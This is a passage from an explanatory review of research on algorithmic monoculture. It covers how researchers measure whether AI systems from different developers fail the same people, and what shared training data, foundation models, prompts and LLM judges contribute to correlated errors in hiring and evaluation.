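| Baek and colleagues | Firms use a shared score strategically instead of all interviewing from the top | Gain, with more hires from the same interviews | More get jobs, though the highest scorers may have fewer offers to choose from |

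## How is homogeneity measured?

The models of hiring compare firms that share every error with firms whose errors are independent. Most real systems lie somewhere in between. To find out where, researchers run several systems on the same cases and count how often they fail together. The counting is fairly simple, but it is harder to decide how many shared failures to expect from systems with nothing in common.

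### Counting the people whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) records which systems fail which people in a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system failed that person and 0 otherwise. A failure can be a wrong answer or, where there is no right answer, a rejection. The systemic failure rate is the fraction of rows that contain only 1s.

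Suppose three employers each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. The systemic failure rate is 20% if they all reject the same two, and zero if they reject six different people. Each employer's error rate is 20% either way, so an audit of one employer at a time would find no difference.

In the simple model of competing providers, where users find a provider that is right for them if one exists, the systemic failure rate equals the social loss. But the rate is a poor measure of homogeneity, because inaccurate systems often fail the same people by chance. If three independent systems each fail 60% of people, all three will fail the same 21.6%, which is a higher systemic failure rate than that of the three employers who always reject the same candidates.

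Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate by the rate expected from independent systems:

outcome homogenisation = P(all *k* systems fail the same person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ),

where *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the systems' failure rates. For the employers who reject the same two candidates, the ratio is 0.2/0.2³ = 0.2/0.008 = 25. If every candidate gets past at least one employer, it is 0. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail together exactly as often as independent ones would.

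However, a ratio of 0 means little with only ten candidates. If each employer rejected two of them at random, there would be about a 92% chance that no candidate was rejected by all three, and a single candidate rejected by all three would raise the ratio to 12.5. Larger samples have the same problem when the systems are accurate, because joint failures are rare. Bommasani and colleagues found that trends in joint failures were unstable even in tightly controlled experiments.

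The highest possible ratio also depends on the failure rates. Three identical systems have a ratio of 25 if they each fail 20% of people, but only 4 if they each fail 50%. For markets in which people can choose a system, Bommasani and colleagues suggest instead dividing the systemic failure rate by the failure rate of the most accurate system. This gives the share of people failed by that system whom every rival also fails, and it is always 1 for identical systems. But independent systems no longer have a fixed value. Three of them would score 0.04 at a failure rate of 20% and 0.25 at 50%.

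The difference between the observed and expected rates of joint failure can lead to the opposite conclusion from their ratio. Toups and colleagues compared commercial systems on photographs of faces, each of which ten people had labelled with an emotion. The difference was larger for photographs that the labellers disagreed about more, but the ratio was smaller. The ratio can also be very large for very accurate systems. It is about 200 for one set of spoken digits, based on the error rates that Toups and colleagues give, although all three systems fail together on only 0.2% of the recordings.

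Researchers often cannot follow the same person from one system to another, so Bommasani and colleagues also define a version for groups. It multiplies the systems' failure rates within each group, then averages the products over the groups. This version can miss large differences in how often the systems fail the same people. Suppose there are two groups of two people, and two systems each fail one person in each group. The group ratio is 1 whichever people they fail. The individual ratio is 2 if both systems fail the same people and 0 if they fail different ones.

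### Comparing the answers themselves

A count of failures treats all wrong answers alike. But if a question has several wrong answers, two models that choose the same one probably have more in common than two that choose different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore uses the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

P(*A*₁ = *A*₂ | both wrong),

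where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the models' answers. The rate ignores agreement on right answers, which accuracy alone can produce.

Models that picked at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on a test with four options per question, and 12.7% of the time on another test in the study, where most questions have ten options. Raw agreement rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable. A rate of 60% on the first test is 40% of the way from chance to complete agreement, and a rate of 42% on the second is 34% of the way.

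Models can also easily exceed the agreement expected from random picking, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one of three wrong options accounts for 70% of each model's mistakes and the other two account for 15% each, two models that err independently will give the same answer on 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong.

The same-wrong-answer rate does not depend on how often both models are wrong. Two models that are nearly always right could have a rate of 100% and still rarely fail the same person. For yes-or-no questions, the rate is useless for comparing pairs of models because two wrong answers are always the same, so the rate is always 100%.

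Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both right and wrong answers, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It extends error consistency, an earlier measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what their accuracies alone would produce. Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also takes account of how confident each model is:

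CAPA = (*O* − *E*)/(1 − *E*).

The observed agreement *O* is the average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*), where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option *o*, and the sum runs over the options. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If every question has *n* options, the expected agreement is

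*E* = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/(*n* − 1),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right answer. Here *q*₁*q*₂ is the chance that independent models agree on the right answer, and the rest is the chance that they agree on a wrong one, if all wrong options are equally likely. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means complete agreement.

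The table compares the measures for two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one answer.

| Relation between the models' errors | Both wrong | Outcome homogenisation | Same wrong answer when both err | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 20% | 5 | 100% | 1 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 20% | 5 | 0% | 0.42 |
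| Independent questions, same wrong answer whenever both err | 4% | 1 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Independent questions, random wrong answers | 4% | 1 | 33% | 0 |
| Never wrong on the same question | 0% | 0 | undefined | −0.15 |

A user who needs only one right answer is equally badly off in the first two rows, even though the same-wrong-answer rate falls from 100% to 0%. In the last row, CAPA is only slightly negative because two models that are each right 80% of the time must agree on most questions, even if their errors never coincide.

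Goel and colleagues include confidence because a model that gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49% hardly differs from one that gives them 49% and 51%, even though their preferred answers differ. But including confidence can also understate similarity that users would notice. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%, and is right half the time. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is only 0.04, yet two products that used these copies and displayed only the preferred answer would always agree. For such products, it is better to assign the preferred answer a probability of 1, which Goel and colleagues also allow.

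CAPA and the same-wrong-answer rate compare two models at a time. Goel and colleagues extend CAPA to larger sets by averaging over all pairs, but pairwise comparisons do not determine how many people are failed by every system. Suppose three systems each fail two of four people. If one fails Ann and Bob, another Ann and Cem, and the last Ann and Dee, all three fail Ann. If the last instead fails Bob and Cem, no one is failed by all three. Yet in both cases any two systems share exactly one failure, the number expected from independent systems.

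Most of this work also relies on multiple-choice tests, while people mostly use language models to write free text. Nobody has settled how often two independent models should be expected to write similar paragraphs.

### How difficulty creates apparent sameness

The expected rates above treat all cases as equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the cases are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 55%. Two models have these error rates, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 30% of all cases, so the usual calculation predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In fact, both are wrong on

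½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.55² = 15.25%.

The outcome homogenisation of the two models is 1.7, although they share only which cases are hard for them. Adding a third such model raises it to 3.1. If the cases are yes-or-no questions and each model puts all its probability on one answer, the CAPA of two such models is 0.30.

For two models like these, the rate of joint failure is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate across cases, here 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. If some cases are harder than others for both models, that variation therefore looks like homogeneity.

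In hiring, merit has the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues note that every law firm can justifiably reject an applicant who has not passed the bar exam. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures the systemic exclusion rate, the fraction of applicants whom no firm interviews, in a simulation where each firm interviews a quarter of them. If 20 firms chose their quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm ranked applicants perfectly by merit, 75% would get none, but the same would happen if every firm used the same worthless ranking. We therefore cannot tell from the rate alone whether firms are ranking applicants well or sharing a bad ranking.

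*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives an empirical reason to use independence as the baseline. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and assuming that the companies decided independently predicted the rate of systemic rejection very accurately. The same assumption did not fit the applicants in the pymetrics records. But the earlier result is a fair standard for other applicants only if their quality varies about as much as the quality of the applications in that study.

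Toups and colleagues defend independence for a different reason. They argue that a case that is hard for people may be easy for a model, so any correction for difficulty would build in one group's point of view.

They also tested how much of this overlap the difficulty of the images could explain. On photographs of faces, the commercial systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even where the human labellers agreed. On photographs of skin lesions, two models failed together about as often as independence predicts on the 356 images that two dermatologists had both classified correctly, but more often on the 155 that both had got wrong. Two doctors' opinions are a rough guide to difficulty, but difficulty does seem to account for part of the overlap.

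Finally, Toups and colleagues fitted a model with easy and hard cases, like the one above, to the commercial systems' results. For the model to fit, about a quarter of the cases had to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They add that the model assumes the same cases are hard for all the systems, and that this may be because developers built the systems in similar ways.

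### Why the same data can support opposite verdicts

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any finding of monoculture depends on the analyst's choice of null model (a description of how independent systems would behave) and on which models and questions the analyst includes.

To test the effect of the null model, they reanalysed results from the two public leaderboards that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had used. Their null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

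P(correct) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is higher for easier questions, and *aᵢ* describes how much ability matters on that question. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these numbers from the data, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and calculated how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

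Setting the difficulty *dᵢ* to zero for every question made the models appear slightly more alike than under the two earlier measures. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The earlier findings may still be real, because a null model that fits better is not necessarily a better baseline. A flexible enough null model can explain away any correlation. Jo and colleagues prove this with a null model that gives each AI model its own probability of success on each question, set to 1 where the AI model was right and 0 where it was wrong. This null model reproduces the data perfectly and leaves no correlation to explain, even if all the AI models are copies of one another. In their data, the remaining correlations approached zero as they allowed each AI model more separate abilities, up to 64.

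The choice of models matters because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If an analyst tests only copies of one model, the copies are either all right or all wrong on each question, so the analysis classifies every question as very easy or very hard and finds no correlation beyond what difficulty explains. Similarly, Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models. It appeared only as they added models from other companies, whose different mistakes gave a more general estimate of difficulty.

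Jo and colleagues found the same pattern in 57 models that predict income from census records. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked independent when analysed alone, but correlated once they added other kinds of model and some artificial ones that succeeded at random. They also proved that more varied models and questions make the estimates more stable. Estimates of ability and difficulty that fit the data almost equally well can differ by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*h*, where *h* measures variety in the direction in which the models or questions vary least.

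Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford, the models' estimated abilities fall almost on a single line that follows overall accuracy. Independent models would produce this pattern, but so would models too similar to reveal their common flaws, so Jo and colleagues leave the question open. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the models form two clusters that match their developers and model families better than they match strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among these models. This conclusion depends on treating a common origin as part of monoculture rather than as something the null model should account for.

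Goel and colleagues had earlier concluded that question difficulty was not a significant reason why more capable models make more similar mistakes. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found nearly the same average CAPA in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop that Jo and colleagues found. But Goel and colleagues averaged over weak and strong models, so their check does not establish how much of the rise in similarity with capability would remain under a null model that includes difficulty.

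*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a smaller analysis published on the website Future Shock, points the same way as the work by Jo and colleagues. Zinner found a median CAPA of 0.498 between models, but a median correlation of −0.018 after adjusting for question difficulty. These numbers are on different scales, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. The public data are too coarse for others to repeat the full analysis. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, Zinner found a small positive dependence that difficulty did not explain.

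### Which comparison suits which question?

The systemic failure rate is enough, without any baseline, to measure how many people are left with no good option. As Toups and colleagues argue, a person whom every system fails suffers the same consequences whether the case was hard or the systems were alike.

Someone deciding whether to get a second opinion doesn't know whether their own case is hard, so they should compare how often both models are wrong with how often they would be if their errors were independent, without adjusting for difficulty. In the example with easy and hard cases, if one model is wrong about a person, the other has a 51% chance of being wrong too (15.25/30), rather than the 30% expected under independence. A measure that adjusted for difficulty would show no dependence between the models, which would make a second opinion look more useful than it is.

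To learn whether a shared component makes errors coincide, researchers need to compare systems that share it with equally accurate systems that do not, using the same cases so that difficulty affects both groups equally. Suppose that in the same example, two models with a common base are both wrong on 18% of cases, and two with separate bases are both wrong on 15.25%. Sharing the base then accounts for 2.75 of the 9 percentage points between 18% and the rate expected under independence. Bommasani and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study shared training data.

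Adjusting for difficulty is appropriate when the question is whether models share flaws beyond a tendency to err on the same hard cases. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to include a varied set of models, choose the null model on theoretical grounds rather than by fit, and repeat the analysis with every null model they consider reasonable. If the results differ, the analyst should look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did with the clusters of related models.

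In hiring, a study of wrongful exclusion should count only rejections of people who could have done the job, but those people are hard to identify. If researchers judge merit by employers' past ratings, any prejudice the employers share will bias the measure of merit, and adjusting for that measure will hide the exclusion the prejudice causes.

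## Does building on the same data or foundation model make errors coincide?

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that if deployed systems share components, more people will get the bad outcome from all of them. They tested it in 2022 by varying what a set of models shared and measuring outcome homogenisation, which is how often the models all fail together relative to how often they would if their errors were independent. Sharing training data usually increased homogenisation. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which depended on how they adapted the model.

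### Sharing training data

The data tests used three datasets: US census survey records of 3.6 million people, 1,000 German credit contracts, and the records of 21,790 American law students. Two or three models each predicted a different fact about each person. With the census records, one model predicted whether the person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. A systemic failure was a case in which every prediction about a person was wrong.

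Bommasani and colleagues compared models that all trained on data from the same *n* people with models that each trained on data from their own *n* people, drawn from the same dataset. They repeated the comparison with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

Error rates were nearly identical whether the models shared a sample or used separate ones, but homogenisation was generally higher when they shared one. Exceptions included some census comparisons in which separate samples produced as much homogenisation or more. In the census data, homogenisation stayed close to 1 for racial groups but was consistently higher for individuals, so an audit that only compared error rates by race would have missed most of it.

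The two conditions differed only slightly, since even the separate samples came from one dataset. Data that companies collected themselves would differ more. Each model also predicted something different, whereas the models of competing companies would probably have more in common. For example, two companies that trained the same logistic regression on the same records for the same task would end up with identical models.

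Companies can also share only some features. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, leaving a different feature out of each. All the models' errors were at least moderately correlated. The correlations were strongest among models that lacked only a minor feature, such as the number of households, and still shared the most informative ones, location and income. A company that adds a few minor features of its own to a vendor's strong ones may therefore make much the same mistakes as the vendor's other clients.

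### How a shared sample aligns errors

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons a model might fail a particular person. The training sample may not represent people like them, or the sample may be adequate but random choices in training, such as the initial weights, may still produce a model that fails them.

Suppose three companies' models each have a 30% chance of failing a certain applicant. If failure depends only on which data were sampled, and the companies share that data, all three models fail the applicant together 30% of the time. If the companies share data but train separately, and failure depends only on chance in training, all three fail together just 2.7% of the time. Sharing data therefore does more harm when failures come from gaps in the data than when they come from chance in training.

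In the clearest case, a small group is missing from the sample. If the group makes up a fraction *p* of the population, a random sample of *n* people contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population and a sample of 1,000, that probability is 37%. Suppose a model fails the group whenever the sample contains none of its members. Three companies that share a sample then all fail the group 37% of the time, compared with 5% if each draws its own sample.

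Separate samples help here because the companies have data on 3,000 people between them. If they all trained on the pooled data, the chance that all three failed the group would again be 5%, and each company's chance of failing it would drop from 37% to 5%. In the tests by Bommasani and colleagues, the models with separate samples were also trained on data from two or three times as many people in total. Part of the harm they attribute to sharing may therefore come from having less data overall.

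More data reduces this kind of failure only gradually. In the example, the shared sample would have to include about 4,600 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires the sample to grow in proportion to log(1/γ), whatever the learning method.

### Sharing a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues tested image models on photographs of celebrities. In each pair of models, one predicted whether the person was wearing earrings and the other predicted whether they were wearing a necklace. Some pairs started from CLIP, a foundation model that OpenAI had pretrained on images and their captions. Other pairs had the same architecture but started from random weights and learned only from the celebrity photographs.

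Linear probing adapts a foundation model by training only a linear predictor, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. BitFit fine-tunes only the bias terms, the constants added at each layer. For text, the researchers compared all three on RoBERTa, an early language model, with separate tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech.

They expected homogenisation to increase with the share of the foundation model that stayed the same. The table shows how the methods ranked.

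| Method | Foundation model's weights left unchanged | Predicted homogenisation | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 100% | Highest | Second | Highest |
| BitFit | 99.92% | Second | Not tested | About the same as fine-tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | Third | Lowest | About the same as BitFit |
| Training from scratch | No foundation model | Lowest | Highest | Not tested |

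The models trained from scratch, which shared no foundation model, were the most homogeneous. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from doing the same. If so, sharing a foundation model can make errors less alike than training every model from scratch on the same small dataset would.

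This comparison does not isolate the effect of a shared base, because the models trained from scratch still shared their training photographs and architecture. No pair of models started from two different foundation models. The text results provide little evidence about individuals, because each task used different texts, so the researchers could only compare error rates for texts that mentioned men, women or neither.

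Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models from shared bases, but they compared average error rates on whole tasks. They found that bases that did well on one task tended to do well on similar ones. This could be true even if no two models fine-tuned from the same base ever failed on the same case.

### Why the method of adaptation matters

Probing produced more homogeneous outcomes than full fine-tuning for both images and text, probably because a frozen representation leaves the companies' predictors less room to differ. A linear predictor with weights *w* gives two representations *z* and *z*′ scores that differ by at most ‖*w*‖ × ‖*z* − *z*′‖, where the bars denote length. Each company's predictor will therefore give nearly the same score to two photographs with nearly the same representation, unless its weights are very large.

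If the companies only probe the base model, the same photographs are hard for all three rash apps to tell apart. If they fine-tune it, the apps might learn to distinguish different serious rashes from harmless ones, so their remaining errors would overlap less.

Chance also affects probing less than fine-tuning. Standard methods for training a linear predictor on fixed features give essentially the same result whatever the starting weights, while fine-tuning a large network can give many different results.

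The number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much models share. BitFit, which fine-tunes only the bias terms, changed fewer than one weight in 1,000, yet its outcomes were about as homogeneous as those of full fine-tuning. Bias terms occur throughout the network, so small changes to them can alter the whole representation.

In image experiments by Jagadeesan and colleagues, better representations sometimes left users worse off. These experiments all used linear predictors on frozen networks, so products made by fine-tuning a foundation model may be less alike than the simulated ones.

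### What language models inherit from their base

CLIP and RoBERTa are much smaller than the models behind today's products. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report the closest controlled test on more recent language models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instruction data (requests with suitable answers). They trained each combination with three different random seeds, which gave 12 models.

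They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, both directly and after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each model had a profile of 32 scores.

Models with the same base had more similar profiles, with an average distance of 1.18, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Grouping the models by instruction data instead gave average distances of 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between groups, close to the 1.25 and 1.27 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

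Companies that fine-tune the same base model on their own examples probably each keep many of its biases. But the effect was moderate, and some biases varied considerably between random seeds. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two. Similar biases also don't guarantee errors on the same cases, since two models could be equally prone to anchoring and still give wrong answers to different questions.

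The pretraining run itself seems to matter too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models from one run share more of their weaknesses than models from separate runs on the same data recipe. Two companies that download the same weights would then share more weaknesses than two that each pretrain their own model on the same recipe.

### How much fine-tuning and prompts can change

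Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how easily fine-tuning can replace a base model's usual outputs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including a few metaphors, and then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had little effect, and the model compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. A single example of the metaphor the model already produced most often had a much larger effect, raising that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The model started using the sandwich metaphor only when the examples included five to seven copies of it.

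Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from pretraining more readily than it creates new ones. That would explain why products with the same base model stay similar after modest fine-tuning on different data. However, the evidence covers only one base model and one kind of creative task, and models that choose the same metaphor are not making an error. Commercial post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, also uses far more data than this fine-tuning did. On multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make similar mistakes and that this tendency was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with post-training amplifying similarity.

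Many companies rent a finished model and write their own instructions, or prompt, for it instead of fine-tuning. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* examined 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. Changing the prompt produced some diversity in predictions even within a single model. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) similarly describes prompts that perform about equally well overall but lead to very different individual outputs. Two lenders that rent the same model could therefore reach different decisions about the same borrower because they worded their prompts differently.

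Prompts may do less to change what a model notices. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), language models reviewed the same material for errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, and the overlap was still 60% when the model was given a different context. Different models shared 37–46%. These figures cover the errors reviewers found, not the ones they missed, and overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer reports. Still, they suggest that a second opinion from the same model under another company's prompt adds less than one from a different model.

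### Comparisons between model families

Models built on different foundation models can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on 483 financial passages, the two best Qwen models shared 60 errors out of 94 passages that at least one of them got wrong. If they had erred independently at the same rates, they would have shared only about 12. A Qwen and a Gemma model shared 58 errors out of 100 such passages, so most of the overlap does not depend on being in the same family.

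*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined a much larger set of 349 models and did find that models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 8 percentage points. But models with the same architecture often have similar training data and developers too, and two models in one family may come from separate pretraining runs. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a shared base.

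There appears to be no published experiment that isolates the effect of a shared base model in current language models and counts the people whom every product fails. Researchers would need to fine-tune several products for the same task from one base, fine-tune equally accurate ones from different bases, and test them all on the same cases. Itzhak and colleagues had part of what this requires, because they gave their 12 models a standard knowledge test to check that the fine-tuning had worked. However, they compared only the scores, not which questions each model got wrong.

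## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A customer who distrusts one company's product can try another's, but this helps less the more often the two products fail on the same cases. They do so more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when the companies share no known component.

### Commercial systems before chatbots

Toups and colleagues measured this with records from an audit of commercial prediction services between 2020 and 2022. The audit compared three competing services on each of three tasks. Google, Microsoft and Face++ named the emotion on a face; IBM, Google and Microsoft recognised spoken commands; and Google, Amazon and Baidu judged whether a text was positive or negative. The auditors used three or four datasets per task, eleven in all.

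In every dataset, all three services failed together more often than independent errors would predict. The table shows four of the eleven.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Food-delivery reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
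| Yelp reviews | 4%, 11%, 49% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

When the most accurate service failed on a case in these four datasets, both of its rivals failed on it too about half the time.

The services improved over the three years but corrected few of the cases that all of them got wrong. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance in which one service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the improving service could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct.

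Amazon's service, for example, cut its error rate on the food-delivery reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, which means it classified about 300 more reviews correctly. It got 78 reviews right that all three services had previously got wrong, but it also began to get 78 others wrong that both rivals were already getting wrong, so the number of reviews that all three misclassified stayed the same.

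One possible reason is that the cases every company gets wrong are the hardest, so companies fix them last. But a company competing for users would gain the most from fixing these cases, because it would be the only one serving those users correctly. Either these companies were not improving their services to win such users, or they could not find a way to serve them.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-lesion models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but the overlap varied significantly with skin colour only for the models. On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. A second opinion from the other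 model would therefore have helped patients with dark skin least.

Toups and colleagues suspected that the commercial services shared data or components, but they couldn't test this because they knew too little about how the companies had built the services.

### Wrong answers that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined more than 350 language models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, HELM, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, Hugging Face's, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair of models, including pairs from different companies, gave the same wrong answer more often than random picks would have.

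The study also estimated how much a shared company, a shared architecture and accuracy each contribute to this agreement. The table shows what these estimates imply for pairs of models with different architectures.

| Pair of models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% | 46% |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average, different companies | 74% | 45% |

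On HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy matters far more than a common company does in whether two models make the same mistakes. A buyer who picks the best models from two companies can expect them to share more of their wrong answers than two mediocre models from one company. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which consists of open models, a common company matters slightly more than accuracy and slightly less than a common architecture.

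Some pairs of models make such similar mistakes that an undisclosed connection between them seems likely. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 3,100 HELM questions, and gave different wrong answers on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

They also had 20 models from five companies rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were strongly correlated across models, at about 0.65. However, the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating, so any mistake in the human rating looks like an error shared by all the models. Such mistakes would produce some correlation even if the models' own errors were independent.

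Jo and colleagues showed that much of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappears if the baseline allows some questions to be harder than others.

The pattern also appears in harder, more specialised work. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 1,125 questions from real research problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Four top models, from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, tended to do well and badly on the same kinds of problem. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across problem types was above 0.8.

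These correlations are weak evidence of shared flaws. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. If the second task is harder, models with nothing in common would show the same gap.

On 4 of 22 questions about making a class of porous materials, all four models gave the same wrong answer. If each had independently been wrong on 30% of the questions, we would expect all four to be wrong together on about 0.2 of the 22, even counting cases where their wrong answers differed. But the sample is small, and a few very hard questions could account for the result. Song and colleagues conclude that taking a majority vote among companies' models may do little for the questions that are hardest for current models.

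*Monoculture or Multiplicity* found that the models it compared were similar, but that people were rarely excluded with no recourse. The models included commercial ones and open ones with between 1 billion and 141 billion parameters. Both findings can be true because a person needs only one model that gets their case right. A wide range of models is more likely to include one than the two or three products that compete in a typical market.

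### When models judge models, or applicants

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge model without an answer key counts an answer as right when it matches the judge's own, so it also gives credit for mistakes the two models share.

Suppose a judge model would answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, another model answers 60 correctly, and both are wrong on 15. Both are then right on 55. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15, which is HELM's average rate, a judge that accepts answers matching its own will accept 55 + 9 = 64 and overstate the other model's accuracy by four percentage points. If they matched on only 5 of the 15, as expected if each picked a wrong option at random, the judge would accept 60 and the score would be correct.

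*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that every model tested as a judge on HELM tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A company that uses a rival's model to check its own product may therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

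*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. When 20 firms using a mixture of models each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That is far fewer than the 75% that a single shared model would exclude, but far more than random choices would exclude. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates.

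The researchers then simulated a stable matching between firms and applicants. Among the markets where firms used language models, firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of the five companies. These models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate, and their accuracy helped the firms more than extra variety would have.

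Applicants with jobs were happiest with their employers when every firm used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that applying widely helps less when firms share a model. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

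### When no answer is wrong

When models from different companies get the same test question wrong, it is hard to tell whether they share a flaw or the question is difficult. Requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree," avoid this problem. If the models all name the same tree, difficulty isn't the reason, because a model that can name one tree can name others.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Models from different companies gave very similar answers. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone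 cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases word for word.

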